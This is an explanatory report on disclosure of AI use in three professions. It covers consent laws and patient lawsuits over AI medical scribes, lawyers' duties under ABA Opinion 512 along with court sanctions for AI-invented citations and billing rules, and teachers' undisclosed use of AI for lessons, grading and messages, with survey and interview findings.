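The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Dear doctor* (2026) counts 39 one-party states, plus the District of Columbia, and 11 all-party states: California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Washington. Other lists differ slightly, partly because some states have separate rules for phone calls and in-person conversations. The rules also apply to patients, so a patient in a one-party state can record her doctor even if the doctor objects, though the doctor may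 then end the appointment.

Doctors in states that require everyone's consent to a recording can ask for it in a few sentences. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for physicians in California, provides a script. The doctor tells the patient that the recording is optional and that refusing won't affect her care, then asks for permission to use the tool "for today's visit". If the patient agrees, the doctor writes in the chart that she gave verbal consent before the visit began. Separately from consent, the guide also includes a reminder for clinics to sign a business associate agreement with the vendor.

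Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said in The Mercury News' *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026) that clinics should ask for patients' consent to using AI separately from the usual paperwork, ask more than once, and let patients change their minds.

An AI scribe sends the conversation to an outside company, whereas a recording that stayed on the doctor's phone would involve only the people in the room. This complicates the law, because courts have to decide whether the company is the doctor's tool or a third party listening in. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, describe two early rulings on similar software for phone calls, which reached different conclusions.

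In November 2025, a federal court in California let *Valencia v. Invoca* go ahead, a case against a company whose AI analysed customers' calls. The court held that the company could count as an eavesdropper if it was capable of using the conversations for its own purposes. Other courts require proof that a company used them that way. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a case over AI that transcribed calls to dental clinics. The plaintiff had sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of their business, and the court found that transcription was part of the service this provider sold. The dismissal left her free to sue again. Farley and Saladrigas expect more plaintiffs to rely on state laws as a result.

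### The lawsuits over scribes

Since late 2025, at least four groups of patients have sued health systems over AI scribes. All four cases involve Abridge, a widely used scribe. The claims below are allegations, and no court is publicly known to have decided whether any of them are true.

Jose Saucedo filed **Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare** in San Diego Superior Court in November 2025. He alleges that he learned his July appointment at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic had been recorded only when he read his medical notes. The notes said he had been told about the recording and had consented. Saucedo says neither happened, and that Abridge's software inserted such statements into patients' charts automatically. De Marco's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* reports that Saucedo also alleges the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording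 when he contacted it. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. He wants damages, corrected records and an order to stop Sharp using the tool without proper consent. Sharp told de Marco that it could not comment on pending litigation. In May 2026, Farley and Saladrigas still listed the case among those to watch, along with *Stewart v. Kurien*, another Californian suit that alleges false consent notes.

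The allegation about the notes is the most serious in any of the four cases. A chart entry is normally a clinic's best evidence that a patient agreed, but an entry that software writes by default shows only that someone switched the software on. The Californian consent guide recommends almost the same sentence, but the doctor writes it after asking the patient.

In *Washington v. Sutter Health*, filed in federal court on April 8, 2026, three patients sued two Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. In the *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by their law firm, Potter Handy, they allege that they received no clear notice that an AI platform, Abridge, would record their visits and send the audio to outside servers. They also allege, but only "upon information and belief", that the recordings may have been used to improve Abridge's models. Lawyers use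 that phrase for what they suspect but can't yet prove. Hughes's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* includes no response from either health system, and no ruling is publicly known.

The potential damages partly explain lawyers' interest. California's privacy act allows $5,000 for each violation, or three times the actual damage if that is more, and the state's medical confidentiality law allows $1,000 without proof of harm. If a court awarded $5,000 for each of the 100,000 patients in the Sharp case, the total would be $500 million. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that plaintiffs have used such figures to win settlements from hospitals over tracking software on their websites. It also warns that complying with HIPAA is not a complete defence, because these state laws can impose their own consent requirements.

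O'Brien (2026) reported in November, in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, that a class action in Pittsburgh accuses Allegheny Health Network of violating Pennsylvania's wiretapping law by using Abridge. Pennsylvania requires all parties to consent to a recording, so the case resembles the Californian ones. The network has made no publicly known reply.

A parent in Ohio has sued Dayton Children's Hospital in federal court (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, November 29, 2026). She alleges that nobody told her family that an AI scribe was running during her two children's care, which included mental health services. She also alleges that Abridge, the scribe's maker, used the recordings to improve its products, and that the hospital didn't mention this when it did ask parents for consent. According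 to the lawsuit, the hospital had adopted Abridge in all its clinics by May 2025, but local television reported around that time that only about a quarter of its providers were using it. The hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations and uses secure tools that comply with HIPAA.

Ohio doesn't require everyone in a conversation to consent to its recording, so a clinician there can generally consent on her own. The alleged use of the recordings for product development therefore matters more to this case than the failure to mention the microphone. The hospital's reply about HIPAA addresses the release of information to Abridge, but not what the parents knew.

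### Can patients obtain the recording?

A patient who disputes a note, or the claim that she consented, would want to hear the recording of the visit. In August 2026, a Washington State judge ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that patients have no right to it. The judge held that a scribe's recording serves an administrative purpose and is like a doctor's handwritten notes. The American Medical Association calls this one of the first such rulings in the country. Courts in other states don't have to follow it.

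The comparison with handwritten notes has some logic, since the doctor needs the recording only to produce the official record. But a recording also contains what the doctor would have left out of handwritten notes. Omissions are the most common error in scribes' drafts, and a patient who reads only the finished note can check it only against her memory. Someone suing a clinic might still get the audio through the court's usual procedures for exchanging evidence, if the vendor hasn't deleted it.

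Washington also requires everyone's consent to record a conversation. A patient there can refuse to let her doctor record the visit, but if she agrees, the doctor can refuse to give her the recording. If she wants her own, she can ask the doctor for permission to record the visit on her phone.

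## When must lawyers tell clients that they use AI?

Lawyers in the United States don't have to tell clients about every use of AI. Under the main national guidance, they must tell a client who asks, and must raise the subject themselves when AI affects the fee or an important decision. They also need informed consent before entering a client's information into some AI tools. Most of this guidance is advisory, and the states differ on the details. When a lawyer doesn't tell the client, the AI use often comes to light in court, after someone looks up a citation and finds that the case doesn't exist.

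### How hidden use comes to light

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A language model asked to find them may produce names, dates and quotations that look right but don't come from any real case, an error called a hallucination. Clients rarely have the means to check citations, but the opposing lawyer has good reason to do so. One Alabama judge called that lawyer the "first gatekeeper" against the misuse of AI.

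The judge, Justice Mendheim, was writing about a family dispute that the Supreme Court of Alabama decided in April 2026. McCool (2026) recounts in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart* that Laurie Ibach and her brother Mark had sued their uncle Bruce over two family trusts. Their grandmother had changed the arrangements so that everything went to Bruce, and they alleged that he had unduly influenced her. The trial court ruled that they had sued too late. They appealed, and their lawyer, W. Perry Hall, filed an opening brief full of misquoted and non-existent cases.

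Bruce's lawyers pointed out the false citations. Hall apologised in a footnote to his reply brief, but only for misquoting two articles. He blamed this on using an AI research tool for the first time and promised it would not happen again. In the next sentence, he cited two more cases that do not exist. Another member of the court, Justice Cook, suggested that Hall might have used AI to write the apology.

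At a hearing in February, Hall admitted that he had used AI improperly and accepted sole responsibility. The court dismissed the appeal and refused to allow new briefs. It ordered Hall to pay $17,200 towards Bruce's legal costs and referred him to the state bar for possible discipline. None of the penalties compensated Ibach and her brother.

The court's opinion does not show whether Hall had told his clients about the AI. He wrote the footnote in their names ("Laurie and Mark acknowledge and regret"), but a lawyer can file such a sentence without showing it to the clients. Justice Sellers, who opposed the dismissal, could not imagine that they had consented to citing non-existent cases. They could still have known that Hall used AI for research and assumed that he would check the results.

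In a federal case in Alabama in July 2025, Judge Manasco removed three lawyers over AI-invented citations. She also criticised their client, the Alabama Department of Corrections, for keeping them after it learned of the misconduct. According to Alabama Political Reporter's *Judge sanctions Alabama lawyers over fake AI citations in filing* (2025), she ordered the lawyers to give a copy of her decision to all their clients. Clients with unrelated cases were therefore told about misconduct that the lawyers might never have disclosed voluntarily.

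In June 2026, the Michigan Court of Appeals penalised Ronnie Cromer, a lawyer for a patient suing a hospital, for relying on precedents that AI had invented. The patient also failed to get a new trial (Bloomberg Law, *Michigan Attorney’s AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court*, 2026), though a weak case could have failed even without the invented precedents. The same month, Oregon's Supreme Court dismissed a petition because of false AI-generated citations (Buckley, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, 2026), a penalty that affects the petitioner even if someone else wrote the filing.

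A lawyer's other clients can suffer too. McCool quotes a federal appeals court that caught two lawyers citing fake cases in 2026 and said that judges now viewed the cases of those lawyers' clients "with skepticism".

Courts in these cases punish lawyers for misleading the court, so judges have little reason to ask what the client knew. The cases also reveal only one kind of hidden use, in which nobody checked the AI's research before an opponent or a judge read it. They don't reveal lawyers who check the citations, or who use AI to draft a will or judge the strength of a claim.

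### What can the client do afterwards?

A client who has lost a case this way can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but has to prove that the lawyer was careless and, generally, that a competent lawyer would have got a better result. Ibach and her brother would find that hard to prove, because the trial court had already held that their claims were too late, and Justice Sellers, having reviewed the record, would have ruled against them on the law.

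They might have a better argument for getting back what they paid for the appeal. Justice Mendheim wrote that Hall's work on it was of no benefit to them and that they would apparently have done better representing themselves. A client has even less basis for a claim if her lawyer's AI use causes no visible error, because she first has to discover that AI was used, and her only loss may be an inflated bill.

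Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481, issued in 2018, a lawyer must also tell a current client about a material error. An error is material if it is reasonably likely to harm the client or would reasonably cause the client to consider finding another lawyer. Invented cases in an appeal brief surely qualify. Even if Hall had no duty to mention AI before he used it, by this standard he had a duty to tell his clients what had happened once Bruce's lawyers exposed the citations.

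### The American Bar Association's Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary national body that writes model rules of professional conduct, on which states base their own binding rules. In July 2024 it published Formal Opinion 512, on how the model rules apply to generative AI. ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding (Katten, *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*), and state bars and courts may take a different approach.

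Opinion 512 deals with six duties. Competence requires a lawyer to understand the tool's limits and to check its output as closely as the task demands. Candour forbids false statements to a court, including false citations, and supervision requires a firm's managers to set rules for their staff. A lawyer can breach any of these three duties without hiding anything from the client. Hall breached the duties of competence and candour, and his clients would have lost their appeal even if he had told them about the AI at the start.

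The duties of communication, confidentiality and fair charging can require lawyers to disclose AI use. Model Rule 1.4, on communication, requires lawyers to consult clients about how to pursue their goals and to explain enough for them to make informed decisions. According to the ABA, whether this rule requires disclosure depends on the facts of each case, and disclosure may sometimes be unnecessary.

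However, a lawyer must disclose AI use to a client who asks about it or asks how the lawyer did the work. Clients can also require disclosure in the engagement agreement (the contract for the lawyer's services), and large companies can require it in their written guidelines for outside law firms. These rules help clients who have already thought about AI. A company with its own legal department probably has, but someone in a dispute over a grandmother's trust may not think to ask.

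Lawyers sometimes have to tell clients about AI use without being asked, for example when the AI's output will influence a significant decision. The ABA's Opinion 512 gives the examples of predicting the outcome of a lawsuit and selecting a jury. Suppose a woman's former employer offers her $80,000 to settle her claim. Her lawyer asks an AI tool what a jury would probably award, gets an answer of $60,000, and advises her to accept. Under Opinion 512, the lawyer has to discuss the tool with her, because she would reasonably want to know whether the advice rests on the lawyer's own judgment. If the lawyer only uses AI to shorten the letter accepting the offer, the lawyer probably doesn't have to tell her.

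Lawyers also need to consult clients about AI use that bears on the fee. They may also need to consult a client who hired them for a particular skill, since leaving that work to software could break the agreement or defeat the client's reasonable expectations. This last category is hard to apply because most clients would say they were paying for the lawyer's judgment, and a broad reading would therefore cover nearly all of them.

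For other situations, the ABA lists factors to consider, including how much the task depends on the tool, how much the case depends on the task, and whether knowing about the AI would affect the client's confidence in the work. Under the last factor, if a lawyer keeps quiet for fear of the client's reaction, the expected reaction is a reason to tell the client.

### When is informed consent necessary?

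Opinion 512 requires a lawyer to get a client's informed consent, rather than just tell her, before entering information about her case into a self-learning tool. Such a tool may draw on what users type when it produces later answers, so it might reveal the client's information to other people. The requirement comes from the duty of confidentiality.

To get valid consent, the lawyer has to explain why the tool would be useful, what information would go into it, and how others might see that information or use it against the client. A standard engagement-letter clause that permits AI use isn't enough. The client signs the letter at the start, perhaps before she or the lawyer knows which facts will be sensitive or which tool the lawyer will want, so she has no particular risk to weigh.

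When the rules don't require consent, the ABA still considers the engagement agreement a logical place for general information about AI. IARDC, the agency that registers and disciplines Illinois lawyers, has taken up this idea with a sample notice of AI practices that firms can adapt for their engagement papers or websites. It agrees with the ABA that when a lawyer needs a client's consent, that consent must be informed. But its guide suggests that letting clients opt out of AI may become infeasible. A client who objects to AI could then read a clear notice and still have no choice except to find another firm, which might use the same software.

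Opinion 512 is less clear about whether lawyers need consent to use tools that keep client information private. The consent requirement in its confidentiality section applies to self-learning tools. The communication section refers back to that requirement without repeating that it applies to self-learning tools, so a cautious lawyer might ask for consent before using either kind of tool.

Florida's earlier Opinion 24-1, which Katten quotes, recommends that lawyers get a client's informed consent before using an outside company's generative AI if doing so would release any confidential information. The recommendation applies whether or not the tool learns from that information.

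### How state and city guidance differs

New York City's bar association distinguishes "closed" AI systems, which keep information within a firm's protected databases, from systems such as ChatGPT that may share it with others. Its ethics committee wanted "guardrails" rather than hard restrictions in Formal Opinion 2024-5, according to The Daily Record (2024). The committee did not suggest that lawyers disclose AI built into everyday tools such as Microsoft Word, search engines and the legal research services Westlaw and Lexis, according to Ezel's summary of the opinion, *NYC-BAR 2024-08-07*. Hancock and colleagues similarly think nobody needs a notice about autocorrect, although a research service can now do far more of a lawyer's thinking than a spellchecker does.

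The New York State Bar Association at first took a stricter line. Its AI task force said in 2024 that lawyers should not use AI without giving clients the chance to make an informed decision about it, Legal Dive reported. On October 31, 2026, the association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which put communication, disclosure and consent together in Guideline 4A. The glossary defines "material use" and "consequential use" separately, which suggests that the association no longer treats all AI use alike. The detailed commentary in the 96-page document devotes at most a page to communication, compared with about eight pages on fees.

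These guidelines set out how New York bar leaders expect lawyers to apply existing duties. *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), an article by the compliance software company Captain Compliance, makes clear that the guidelines do not amend the state's binding conduct rules.

The Alabama State Bar's 2026 opinion encourages lawyers to use AI but tells them to be transparent with clients about it to avoid unethically inflated bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*. Justia's fifty-state survey, *AI and Attorney Ethics Rules*, includes guidelines under which a lawyer doesn't have to mention every use of AI, but must mention any use that the client would need to know about to make an informed decision.

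Daily Journal's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* reports that a proposed comment on California's rule about communication would have lawyers inform clients when the use of AI "presents a significant risk". The State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3* describes the proposed rule changes as out for public comment, alongside updated practical guidance. The guidance also covers AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision and which the state's Supreme Court asked the bar to consider in August 2025.

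The same lawyer could therefore reach different answers in different states. Suppose she uses a secure research tool to find cases, checks each one, and bills only for the time she spent. She has probably met Alabama's concern about billing, and she may not have created the kind of significant risk described in California's proposal. The 2024 New York task force would still have wanted her to give the client a choice.

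Disclosure is closer to the default in Australia than under the American Opinion 512, which makes the duty to disclose depend on the circumstances. The legal regulators of Victoria and Western Australia and the Law Society of New South Wales issued a joint statement on AI in December 2024. They expect lawyers to record their use of AI, tell clients when and how they have used it in a matter, and explain its effect on costs if a client asks.

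In August 2026, a committee of the New York City Bar Association called for AI provisions in the ABA's model rules to create a common national standard, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. States could still change or reject any new model rule.

Some uses may be off limits even if the client knows about them. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, December 2026) describes a proposed advisory opinion under which AI agents should never question witnesses in depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment.

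Rules about disclosing AI use to a court are separate from rules about disclosing it to clients. Since June 1, 2026, New York's state courts have let lawyers prepare filings with AI without disclosing it, provided they review the result carefully (New York Unified Court System, 2026). The court can protect itself by insisting on accurate citations, but clients cannot learn from an accurate filing what they are paying for or where their information went.

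### Recording a client or a witness

Lawyers also use AI to record and summarise calls, much as doctors use ambient scribes. New York law lets one party to a call record it without the others' consent, but the state's lawyers have stricter professional duties. They may not record a call with a client unless the client has consented, as the New York State Bar Association's *Attorney Professionalism Forum* explains.

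Lawyers owe much less to witnesses, opposing lawyers and other non-clients than they owe to clients. The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2*, issued on August 5, 2026, addresses the use of AI to record, transcribe and summarize calls with non-clients. Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls* reports that lawyers who have permission may use these tools, but that the association cautioned that this doesn't mean they should. The client has an interest in these calls even when she isn't on them, because a word-for-word transcript of an unhelpful witness could damage her case if the other side obtained it.

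### What may a lawyer charge for a faster memo?

Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour used to spend five hours on a memo about whether a client could end a lease early, so the client paid $1,500. If the lawyer now spends 15 minutes instructing an AI tool and 45 minutes checking the sources and rewriting the draft, the bill should be $300.

The lawyer cannot charge for any of the four hours saved, however good the memo is. Opinion 512 relies on the ABA's 1993 rule that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend. An invoice for five hours would be false even if it carried a notice about AI. If the draft were poor and checking it took three hours, the lawyer could charge for those hours if they were reasonable. The bill would then be $975, including the 15 minutes of instructions.

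Other charges follow different rules under Opinion 512:

| Charge | What the lawyer may bill | What the client must be told |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of work at $300 an hour | $300 | The hourly rate, and the use of AI if she asks or if it bears on the fee |
| A flat fee of $1,500, set when the memo took five hours | Possibly less than $1,500, since the old fee may now be unreasonable | The fee, and the use of AI where it bears on whether the fee is reasonable |
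| $20 that the AI company charges for this memo | $20, at cost | The charge and the reason for it, in advance |
| A general AI subscription for the whole office | Normally nothing extra, because it is overhead | Any different arrangement, in advance |
| Three hours learning a tool for regular use | Nothing, unless the client requested that tool and agreed to pay for the learning | The terms of any such agreement, in advance |

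New York's new guidelines match two of these points. The state bar has told lawyers not to bill for time saved by AI or time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

Opinion 512 doesn't clearly settle whether a lawyer who bills only for the one hour actually worked has to mention AI. The lawyer must consult the client when AI is relevant to whether the fee is reasonable, and a client billed $300 for that hour has little reason to object to the fee. But the client needs to know about the AI to understand the price if the lawyer had estimated five hours, adds a charge for the software, or wants to raise the hourly rate because AI makes each hour more productive.

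Under the rule, the lawyer in the example earns 80 percent less from the memo. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes much of the opinion but argues that it "misfires" on fees. One reasonable objection to the ABA's approach is that a lawyer who has paid for good software and learned to use it well must pass the entire saving on to an hourly client, so the rule rewards lawyers who stay slow. It also gives a dishonest lawyer a reason to hide the AI and keep billing five hours. A client who can't tell how long a memo should take would probably never notice, which helps explain why Alabama's bar links transparency to billing.

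The Daily Record notes that New York City's 2024 opinion, which also bars charging for the time saved, suggests alternatives to hourly billing. The lawyer might offer the lease memo for a flat $700. The client would save $800 on the old price, and the lawyer would earn more than twice the hourly rate for the hour of work. But if the client believes the memo still takes five hours, $700 looks like a generous discount, and she has no reason to ask for a lower price.

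## What are students and parents told when teachers use AI?

Teachers mostly decide for themselves whether to tell students and parents that they use AI. Most American schoolteachers have no formal guidance on AI, unlike American lawyers, who have Opinion 512. Northeastern University, where the best-known dispute took place, recommends that its teachers disclose AI use but doesn't require it. Students often find out the way Hope did with her therapist's message, from something the chatbot or its user left in the text.

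### Lesson material

In February 2025, Ella Stapleton, a final-year student at Northeastern in Boston, found an instruction to ChatGPT to "expand on all areas" halfway through the lecture notes for her organizational behavior class, as Hill (2025) reported in *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it*. A list of leadership traits followed, each with a definition and an example. She then checked the professor's slides and found distorted text, misspellings and photos of office workers with extra body parts.

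The syllabus banned the unauthorised use of AI or chatbots as academic dishonesty. Stapleton objected that the professor was "telling us not to use it" while he used it himself. She filed a formal complaint about his undisclosed AI use and other aspects of his teaching, and asked for her tuition back. *Northeastern college student demanded her tuition fees back* (Nolan, 2025) puts the claim at just over $8,000. After several meetings, university officials refused the refund in May, the day after her graduation ceremony. Because the complaint covered more than AI, the refusal doesn't show how they would have treated the lack of disclosure alone.

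The professor, Rick Arrowood, who had been teaching for nearly two decades, told Hill that he had uploaded his class files to ChatGPT, the AI search engine Perplexity and a presentation generator called Gamma to give them "a fresh look". The results looked great at a glance, and he learned of the flaws only when officials questioned him. He had posted the material online but had not used it in class. He now thinks professors should tell students when and how they use AI.

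Most of the professors Hill interviewed saw nothing wrong with AI-made notes. Paul Shovlin, who teaches English at Ohio University, compared AI-made notes that a professor has edited to the lesson plans and case studies that professors have long taken from publishers. This is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy over using AI, because a professor's notes only have to be good, whereas students write essays to learn, and having AI write them defeats that purpose.

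The comparison with a publisher's case study is a weaker answer to the charge of hiding AI use, because a case study normally carries the publisher's name, while Stapleton had to work out for herself where the notes came from. In its student guide, *AI at Northeastern*, Northeastern University asks students to be honest about how they use AI and calls transparency "always the right choice". The university tells instructors that they need not always follow the same practices as students.

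The Guardian reported a similar complaint in November 2025 from students at the University of Staffordshire in England. Wilkins's *College Students Furious When Their Course Is Taught by AI* reports that the 41 students on a government-funded coding programme objected to AI-generated voice lessons and to slides that a language model seemed to have written. They had noticed stray American English, odd file names and shallow content. In one video, the narrator's British accent suddenly became Spanish.

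One of the students, James, said the university would expel them for handing in AI-generated work, "but we're being taught by an AI". The university restricts students' use of AI to do their work, but has a framework for staff who use it to automate theirs. The students confronted the university, but the material reportedly remained, according to Semafor's *UK college students raise concerns over AI-generated coursework* (2025). A notice about the AI would not have satisfied them, because they already knew about it and James feared he had used up two years on a course done "in the cheapest way possible".

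A trial in Turkey gives some support to the complaint about quality. Researchers gave an AI assistant to some of the 193 teachers they followed in a private school chain, who used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. After ten weeks, these teachers' students found classes less enjoyable, interesting and important than other students did, as Barshay (2026) reports in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. The effect was modest, and average exam results did not change, though they fell among students of the weaker teachers. The researchers did not examine the materials, so they can't say why. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that strong teachers revise what the AI produces, while weak ones use it unchanged.

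### Feedback and grades

When AI writes the comments on an essay, the student may wonder whether anyone read it. Marie, a 22-year-old who gave Hill only her middle name, received an A for an anthropology essay at Southern New Hampshire University in autumn 2024. In the comments section, her professor had accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT, including the marking criteria and a request for some "really nice feedback". Marie concluded that the professor hadn't read any of the essay. The professor told her that she did read her students' essays and used ChatGPT as a guide, which the university permitted. Marie couldn't check this. After a second professor appeared to use ChatGPT in the same way, she moved to another university.

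The workload of marking tempts teachers to use AI. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) calculates that a lecturer who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words about each one reads and writes 85,000 words for a single assignment. But he argues that feedback is one of the main ways students get their teacher's expertise applied to their own work, and that they lose it when the teacher barely engages with the AI's draft.

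Someone also has to justify a grade. Suppose a student gets 58 for an essay, needs 60 to keep her scholarship, and asks where she lost marks. A teacher who marked the essay, or checked the AI's mark against the criteria, can tell her, but one who copied the number from a chatbot can only invent a reason or ask the chatbot for one. If the student doesn't know the teacher used AI, she won't think to ask whether anyone checked its mark.

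### Messages to students and parents

In February 2023, the equity, diversity and inclusion office of Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about a shooting that had killed three people at Michigan State University. A note in small print at the bottom described the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023). The email referred to "recent Michigan shootings", though there had been only one.

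Perrotta (2023), in *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, collected students' reactions for the student newspaper. Samuel Lu found it hard to take the message seriously when the sender hadn't taken the time to put genuine thoughts into words. Joseph Sexton complained that the note didn't make clear what ChatGPT had contributed. Nicole Joseph, one of the deans who signed the email, apologised the next day and called using ChatGPT "poor judgment". Two associate deans then stepped back from their duties, according to *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting* (Castillo, 2023).

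The office disclosed its AI use in a note, and that disclosure set off the outcry. Without the note, most readers would probably have taken the email for an ordinary official statement, so the case gives staff elsewhere a reason not to disclose their own AI use. But students objected to the office using software for its condolences at all, and clearer wording in the note would not have changed that.

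Messages to parents can raise the same doubt about whether anyone cares. Suppose a father writes that his daughter has been crying before school, and the teacher replies with three AI-written paragraphs about open communication. He wanted to know whether the teacher had noticed anything, and a chatbot has no observations of his daughter to draw on. A reminder about a school trip doesn't raise this doubt, because parents only need the date and the packing list to be right.

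### Recommendation letters

Students may never see the recommendation letters their teachers write for admissions officers or employers. A teacher who gives a chatbot a list of grades and clubs may get back a warm letter that would suit many other applicants, or one that includes an invented anecdote. The student is unlikely to discover either fault, and an admissions officer who notices that the anecdote is false may hold it against the student.

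Disclosure is also more complicated here because two people rely on the letter, and telling one of them about the AI doesn't inform the other. The student expects the teacher to draw on what he knows about her, and the admissions officer expects the praise to be the teacher's own judgment.

### How many teachers use AI?

Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reports that 59 percent of American school educators used AI tools for work last year. Of those, 64 percent said it left them more time for the work they considered most important.

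Teachers' use of AI seems to have stopped growing, at least for now. The EdWeek Research Center found that the share of teachers using AI rose from 34 percent in December 2023 to 61 percent in July 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem*). In November 2026, the centre found that educators' use had held steady over the previous year (Langreo, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*).

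Other surveys give higher figures. In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 85 percent of teachers said they had used AI during the school year that ended in 2025, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials, surveyed 11,500 educators around the world and found that 80 percent had used AI, but that includes 22 percent who had tried it only once or twice. The surveys probably differ in part because they define use differently.

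Teachers use AI far more to prepare lessons than to grade students' work. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports that in TPT's survey, 44 percent used it to create teaching resources and 4 percent used it for grading. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) covers a single school district, where educators also used AI less for grading and feedback, but communication with parents was among the more common uses. These figures don't show how many students or parents knew that teachers were using AI.

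### How teachers decide what to hand over

Farooq and colleagues interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. The teachers worked in government, private, charity-run and vocational institutions. For each of twelve tasks, the researchers recorded how much help the teacher would accept from AI.

Some teachers follow a pattern that researchers call standard-anchored delegation. They give AI part of a task when an outside standard, such as a textbook or marking scheme, defines a correct result and they can check the AI's work against it. One teacher had AI write a twelve-question test, compared it with the textbook, and found that only three or four questions matched. He kept using AI for tests because he could catch such failures.

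Nine of the 13 teachers accepted at least an AI draft of a lesson plan. None accepted an AI draft of the learning objectives, because they used the objectives to judge the rest of the plan. Eleven would not use AI to encourage or support students, which depends on knowing the student. Another teacher used AI to analyse marks, but would not let a forecast based on those marks decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital.

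Quiz marking fit the pattern less well. An answer key makes AI marking easy to check, yet only one of the six government-school teachers would let AI draft or do most of it, compared with four of the five private-school teachers. Those who refused said students expected to see the teacher's own effort. So a teacher may trust the AI's marks and still feel that using them would let the class down.

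### What students might conclude from disclosure

The researchers also asked participants whether students should be told about the AI use in two situations. In one, a teacher edits AI-drafted feedback on a weak essay. In the other, AI helps mark a short quiz and the teacher checks the result.

One teacher would always tell students, because they already recognised AI-generated text. Another expected students who were told to dismiss the feedback as AI output that wouldn't help them improve, but supported telling them when AI was used to mark against set criteria, since the teacher could explain the method. A third accepted disclosure for assessment but resisted it for welcome notes and personal remarks. AI use would then go undisclosed in messages much like the one that upset Hope, whose therapist had used AI for condolences.

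A teacher at a charity-run school favoured telling older students and shielding younger ones. She thought parents who found out AI had written a message to them would think the school didn't care about their child.

The student cared most about whether the teacher had exercised any judgment. The student accepted AI wording if it expressed the teacher's own assessment of the work, but not feedback the teacher had pasted without reading. Discovering that a teacher had hidden their AI use would be a reason for the student to go to someone else for help.

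Disclosure was a prominent theme in interviews with nine of the 13 teachers but only one of the four administrators. The administrators differed over who should check AI-assisted work. One said his institute had no policy and that "everyone is using it for their own ease". Another had banned teachers from using ChatGPT after an answer contradicted the textbook, but teachers kept using it informally, and administrators used it for their own work. Such a ban probably discourages disclosure, because a teacher who tells a student about using AI also admits to breaking the rule.

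Farooq and colleagues recommend that teachers describe their review instead of just saying they used AI. For example, a teacher could name the marking scheme and say that she "rewrote the comments on questions 3 and 5". The idea is plausible but untested. The researchers interviewed only one student and no parents, so they mostly learned how teachers expect others to react. Timing probably matters too. Marie's professor said she had read the essays, but only after Marie had seen the exchange with ChatGPT.

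### Rules for staff

Few American schools give teachers clear instructions on using AI. Malek Ash and Senseman (2026) report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that only 18 percent of the 2,069 public schoolteachers surveyed had received formal guidance on AI. For grading and feedback, 58 percent had received no guidance of any kind. Among those who had some guidance on grading, 54 percent said it neither encouraged nor discouraged AI. Langreo reported in May 2026 that at least seven states require school districts to write AI policies.

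Universities' rules tend to be more detailed about checking AI's work than about telling students it was used. Aspen University's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires qualified faculty to review and revise significant AI-generated course content. It also forbids them to upload restricted student information, which the US student-records law FERPA covers too. Southern New Hampshire University tells faculty not to use tools such as ChatGPT "in place of authentic, human-centric feedback". Marie's professor could claim to have followed that rule without telling her students anything.

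Northeastern's general AI policy, revised in March 2025, requires users to check AI output for accuracy. Hill describes the policy as requiring attribution when people use AI, but the passage Nolan quotes applies to scholarly publications and to work for organisations that require authors to be credited. That passage may not cover lecture notes.

The university issued fuller rules for teaching that July in *Standards and Recommendations for the Use of Generative AI* (2025). Instructors must check AI-made materials before sharing them, and "should consider" telling students when and how they use AI in assessment. A university committee must review any use of generative AI to grade essays and other open-ended work, partly because grading can affect students' legal rights. The committee may block a bad tool, but students may still not be told when their teacher uses an approved one.

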